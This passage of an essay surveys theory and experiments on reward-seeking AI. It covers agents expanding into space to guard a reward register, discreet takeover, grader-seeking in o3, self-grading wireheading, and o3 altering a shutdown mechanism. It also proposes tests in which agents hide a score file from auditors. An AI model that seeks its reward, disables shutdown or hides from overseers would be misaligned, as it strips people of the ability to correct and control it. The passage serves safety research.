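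A moving ship is easier to notice than one at rest. Accelerating the one-tonne ship to 1% of the speed of light in a single day takes about 50 billion watts, and a launcher that wasted half its power would give off another 50 billion watts as heat. Anyone watching could see the ship's direction and predict its path, so the agent would be safer if it changed course once it was too far away to follow. Braking also gives off energy, but Armstrong and Sandberg think astronomers would be lucky to catch the brief flash of a probe slowing down. They also think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

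### Whether a copy's reward counts

Expanding into space helps an agent that guards one reward signal only by making that signal safer. It could help much more if the agent also valued the signals its copies receive. Three different goals fit the phrase "my reward", and they lead to the same behaviour as long as there is only one machine, so an agent that had no copies during training might acquire any of them.

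| What counts | What a second copy adds | How far to expand |
|---|---|---|
| The signal in the original register | Nothing directly, though it may serve as a guard | As far as the agent can trust its guards |
| A signal of 1 in at least one register | A spare life | To a small number of separate sites |
| The sum of the signals in all registers | As much as the first | Without limit |

Sandberg and Armstrong assume the second goal in their analysis of backups, where the agent survives as long as any copy does. A few dozen sites are enough for such an agent if they are so far apart that no single disaster can destroy every copy.

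An agent with the third goal resembles the paperclip maximiser. A third of the Sun's output would run about 10²⁶ one-watt machines, each with a register set to 1. Reaching 4.1 billion galaxies would multiply the reward again, so an agent that doesn't discount should accept a near-certain loss of everything for a small chance of success. Discounting limits how far the agent travels, but it would still want as many nearby resources as it could get. With steps of one day and a discount factor of 0.9999, a reward that begins after the 31 years needed to dismantle Mercury keeps about a third of its value, which is ample reason to start. With steps of one second, the agent would still copy itself onto every computer it could reach within a few hours.

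The first goal gives the weakest case for expansion. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely, "being many or being smart", and argues that an individual has to rely on the second. An exact copy of the agent wouldn't be a reliable guard, because its program would be to protect "my register", which on the new machine means the new register. The agent would have to write a different program whose final goal is the signal in the original register, and trust that it had written it correctly.

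A simple model shows how far that trust can stretch. Suppose that with *n* guards the agent's hazard rate per year is

$$h(n)=0.001+\frac{0.01}{1+n}+qn$$

The middle term is the danger that guards reduce, and *q* is the chance per year that any one guard turns on the agent and destroys its reward channel. With no guards, the agent lasts 91 years on average. If *q* is one in a million, the best number is 99 guards, which raises the average to about 834 years. With 9,999 guards, the average falls back to 91 years because there are so many guards that could turn on the agent, even if building them takes no resources. If *q* is one in ten thousand, the best number is nine.

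Sending probes directly to their destinations reduces one source of betrayal, the drift of goals through repeated copying. Armstrong and Sandberg note that only two or three generations of copying would separate home from almost every reachable star. If each generation carries a 0.1% chance of a changed goal, 99.8% of the machines would still have the original goal after two generations, compared with fewer than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 short hops. But in a fleet sent to 4.1 billion galaxies, the remaining 0.2% would be about 8 million machines with changed goals, any of which could multiply. Hunting them down may not work, since Kipping cites simulations in which probes that prey on other probes barely reduce the number of their prey.

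Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects a strategic AI to avoid runaway copying for this reason. Each probe would make at most two or three others, under inspection, and its makers would keep the power to shut it down. But an inspector 100 light years away would wait at least 200 years for an answer. And if a guard's goal drifted towards its own reward signal, it would have the same reasons to disable its off switch as the original agent had on Earth.

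## What experiments show about trained systems

An agent has a reason to protect its reward signal, on Earth or in space, only if its goal is to get reward. Theorists can write that goal into an ideal agent such as AIXI, but real systems acquire their goals in training, and researchers have to find out afterwards what those goals are. Some experiments test whether training turns language models into reward-seekers. Others, on small models and agents in grid worlds, test what a trained system does when it can set its own reward.

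### Whether training makes reward the goal

Alex Turner, who was lead author on the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that a trained agent need not want reward at all. Reward changes the agent so that the computations that led to it run more readily next time. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments concern rubbish and bins, not the button, so the reward strengthens routines such as grabbing any rubbish near the centre of its view.

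If the robot later learns how the button works, it can foresee that pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and that it would then leave the rubbish where it is. It therefore avoids the button. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent rejects a new utility function for the same reason. A robot that pressed the button by accident early in training might still develop the habit, so Turner suggested keeping the button out of its reach until it could understand the effects.

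Steven Byrnes, who described the bargain with a reward button on a wall, accepts this argument for some designs but expects a different result from agents that learn a model of the world, learn how good each situation is, and plan using both. Byrnes thinks brains work this way. A button press is easy to notice and comes just before every reward, so a few presses should be enough to make such an agent plan for more of them. The agent might at first want people to press red buttons in general, but if it kept learning, it would find that the other buttons bring no reward and correct the mistake.

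Byrnes's agent wants the button pressed, which is slightly different from wanting the reward number that pressing it produces. Either goal would give the agent something to protect. Byrnes doubts that it would also want reward for its own sake, but doesn't rule this out.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other goals similar to reward-seeking. The usual reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, meaning one training task from start to finish. An AI might instead want strong reinforcement for each action, or want developers to deploy it whatever its reward. These goals would lead to very different behaviour in space. An agent that cares only about an episode lasting a few hours has no use for an asteroid that takes years to reach, while one that wants as much deployment as possible could use every computer it manages to build.

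### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the developers behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the models believed about the grader.

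Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer a longer one. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

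The opposing preferences are essential because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

To check the method, researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

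The researchers then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training, without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late snapshots sided with the grader more often than the early ones. The results changed much less across snapshots when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task.

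| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had seen any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewards completion. It became honest only when it believed honesty would score well. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

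This is good evidence that reward training can make a model seek its grader's approval, at least in coding. It is weaker evidence that training can make a model seek reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues also count models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. A model that pleased its grader only to avoid retraining would have no reason to protect its reward signal once nobody could retrain it.

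Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell which kind it is. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned about what its testers wanted and what they wanted it to think they wanted. That reasoning would support nearly any interpretation.

The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that reward training always produces reward-seeking, though a single attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

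The same model can also behave differently from one setting to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the company's worst training tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded work but refused dangerous requests as reliably as the ordinary version. It complied with such requests only when the researchers both told it that they would grade it and put a grader in plain view. A model like this might pursue reward only when its situation resembled a graded task, which would make it unlikely to carry out a billion-year plan to guard its reward register.

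Low rates of cheating don't rule out reward-seeking. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A reward-seeker that expected to be caught would also have behaved well. And a model that cheats on a test has not thereby taken control of its reward channel.

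### Which habits spread in training

If reward-seeking appears in some models and not others, it would help to know what makes it spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most discussion of why traits spread rests on qualitative arguments, and van der Weij and his colleagues want measurements that let researchers compare and test them.

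*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price devised for changes in gene frequency. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

For a model in training, *z* can be 1 when an attempt at a task has a certain trait and 0 when it doesn't, and *w* can be the attempt's reward. The equation then gives the change in the share of attempts with the trait, under the simplifying assumption that training repeats each attempt in proportion to its reward.

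Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 of 100 attempts. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the other 90 succeed 50% of the time, which makes 8 successes with this trait and 45 without. After one round of selection, the trait's share rises from 10% to 8/53, or about 15%. The trait spreads because it accompanies success, even if the designers never reward it directly. If no attempt has the trait, its covariance with success is zero and selection alone can't create the trait.

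The variety of training tasks may matter because a shortcut for one kind of puzzle helps only with that puzzle, whereas working out what the grader checks could help with every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough.

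These accounts make it plausible that larger training runs would produce reward-seeking agents. They don't show how long a horizon such an agent would have, because training that rewards each task separately never tests the agent's preferences about the next million years.

### A button that relieves every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a limited reward and an easy way to collect it without doing the task. In the main task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. The reward for success is between 0.1 and 1, and is higher the sooner the agent finishes.

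The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent satisfies it. The agent's total drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. When *D* falls, the agent receives a reward equal to the fall.

In half of the runs, the agent had one extra action, a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gave an immediate reward of 0.75. The button falsified an input to the reward function without changing the function itself.

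Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task with a different layout, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

It would be natural to conclude that the button simply paid better than the task, but a short proof shows otherwise. The need reward at step *t* is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. When we add these rewards over an episode of *T* steps, every drive between the first and the last cancels:

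$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\cdots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

The drive is a sum of squares, so *D*_T can't be negative, and no agent can collect more than 0.75 however often it presses. Growing needs produce negative rewards, and a later press returns only what the agent has lost since the previous one. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, 40 steps after a press each need has reached 0.25 and the drive is 0.1875. The agent has lost that much reward, and another press gives back exactly the same amount.

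Discounting doesn't break the cap. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

$$D_0-\Big[(1-\gamma)\big(D_1+\gamma D_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big)+\gamma^{T-1}D_T\Big]$$

Nothing inside the square brackets can be negative, so the total still can't exceed 0.75.

An agent that solves the task can do much better by pressing the button at the start and then walking to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main task and found that, after discounting, pressing once or twice and then solving the task was worth at least 1.46 in every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7, so they had failed to learn a policy worth twice as much by their own reward.

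The agents did not press the button obsessively either, unlike Olds and Milner's rats. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press on 14% of steps, and these agents typically pressed on 6% to 27%, depending on the setting. Their choices stayed close to random throughout training. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them.

Part of the explanation may be that the button removed the rewards that guide agents toward the goal. When a need is at 0.5, opening the door gives a reward of about 0.25. With the button, the average drive in one setting was 0.035. If the three needs were equal, each would be about 0.11, and opening the door would give a reward of about 0.01. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no need reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 for comparable agents with the button.

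A charge for each press restored the task:

| Charge per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a charge of 0.1 would not be enough. In a calculation on a smaller grid, the best policy stops pressing once the charge exceeds about 0.011. The agents charged 0.01 were therefore close to the point where they should have stopped, but they kept pressing throughout their long episodes.

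The penalty worked because it was subtracted from the task reward, while the button changed only the needs. An agent that controlled its whole reward channel could ignore the penalty.

The experiment shows that an easy way to collect a reward can disrupt a standard learning method even when the reward is limited. It gives little support to the idea that a satisfied agent withdraws. The grid held no extra energy to gather and no one who might remove the button, and the episode lasted at most 640 steps. An agent whose goal needed few resources would have looked as idle as one that had failed to learn.

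### Models that grade their own work

Language models can also learn to inflate a reward that they control. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on summarising news, judging whether film reviews were positive, and simple arithmetic. The models graded each of their answers between 0 and 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

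The results for summaries show why the comparison is needed:

| Training condition | What happened on summaries |
|---|---|
| Outside score sets the reward; no self-grade | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Outside score sets the reward; self-grade ignored | Self-grade about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Self-grade sets the reward | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05 |

The models graded their own summaries too highly even when the grades did not affect their reward. When the grade was used as the reward, the gap between grade and accuracy grew to about 0.92. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of this gap, and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart, the gap was only about 0.20.

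Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy if inflating always brings a reward of 1, honest work brings at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1, and the option to inflate never goes away. Both choices then leave the agent with the same later opportunities, so it loses at least 1 − *r* on average each time it is honest. If honest work averages 0.2, the agent loses an average of 0.8 per honest round. The result holds at any discount factor.

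The proof doesn't imply that the agent must neglect its task, because a model that awards itself 1 gets the same reward whether its answer is good or bad. One of the two models, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

The proof also assumes that inflating a grade never makes it harder to inflate the next one. No one in the experiment could notice the false grades and take the grading away, so the models had no reason to conceal or defend what they were doing. The training may have strengthened a habit of writing high numbers, as Turner described, so it does not establish that either model wanted a high grade.

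### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Shutdown tests examine more directly whether a system would defend itself. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered a mechanism that was about to shut it down. One hypothesis is that training on hard problems rewards a model for getting past obstacles to a solution.

Such results show that a trained model can interfere with its off switch without anyone asking it to, but not that it does so to protect its reward. It might interfere because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, or because it has learned to remove obstacles regardless of their purpose.

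Researchers could separate these motives by changing when the score becomes final. Suppose a model has ten problems to solve and learns that the computer will switch off after the fifth. In one version of the test, its score depends on all ten problems. In the other, the model knows that its score is already final after the fifth. A model that wants to solve the problems would have a reason to resist the shutdown in both versions, while one that wants only its score on this task would have a reason only in the first. The result would be harder to interpret for a model that also wanted reward from later tasks, since it too would have a reason to resist in both versions.

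### An experiment on guarding and hiding

None of these experiments lets an agent that controls its reward signal choose between gathering resources to protect the signal and moving it somewhere safer. A grid world could offer that choice. The agent would start with a register set to 1, which gives it one unit of reward per step. A patrol would have a 1% chance per step of finding and destroying the register.

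The agent could spend ten steps carrying the register to a distant corner, where the danger falls to 0.1% per step. Or it could spend 30 steps collecting blocks and building a wall, which would cut the danger to 0.01%. Until it finished either job, the 1% danger would remain. If the job takes *d* steps and leaves a danger of *h* per step, the plan is worth

$$V=\frac{1-a^d}{1-a}+\frac{a^d}{1-\gamma(1-h)},\qquad a=0.99\gamma$$

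The first part is the expected reward while the agent works, and the second is the expected reward afterwards.

| Discount factor | Stay put | Hide | Build the wall | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.2 | Hide, by very little |
| 0.99 | 50 | 84 | 77 | Hide |
| 0.999 | 91 | 457 | 678 | Build the wall |

The researchers could train a separate agent at each discount factor and check whether the agents' choices changed in the same way. They could then make the corner as safe as the wall. Hiding would then be the best plan in every row because it takes less time than building. An agent that still built the wall would have learned to build out of habit rather than to weigh the dangers.

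A further test could leave more blocks outside the finished wall, where fetching them would expose the register to the patrol without making it safer. A reward-seeker that understood this would stay inside, so an agent that understood it and kept fetching blocks would be expanding for some reason other than protecting its reward.

Metoyer's agents fell far short of the best policy. If agents in the grid did too, a wall or a hideout might reflect poor learning rather than a preference, so the researchers would need to calculate the best policy separately and repeat the training many times. The agents would also have to lose the register in many training episodes to learn how dangerous the patrol was. A real agent that permanently loses its reward channel can't learn from the loss, so the grid wouldn't show how such an agent judges a danger it has never faced.

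A version for language models could use Højmark and colleagues' method. Two copies of a model would control a file that records their score. One copy's documents would say that extra servers best protect the file from auditors who might correct it. The other's would say that extra servers attract auditors and that a small offline machine is safer. If the first copy acquired servers and the second moved the file offline, they would be acting on their beliefs about what keeps the score safe. If both acquired servers, the researchers would have to look for another cause, such as the many stories about AI takeover in both copies' training text.
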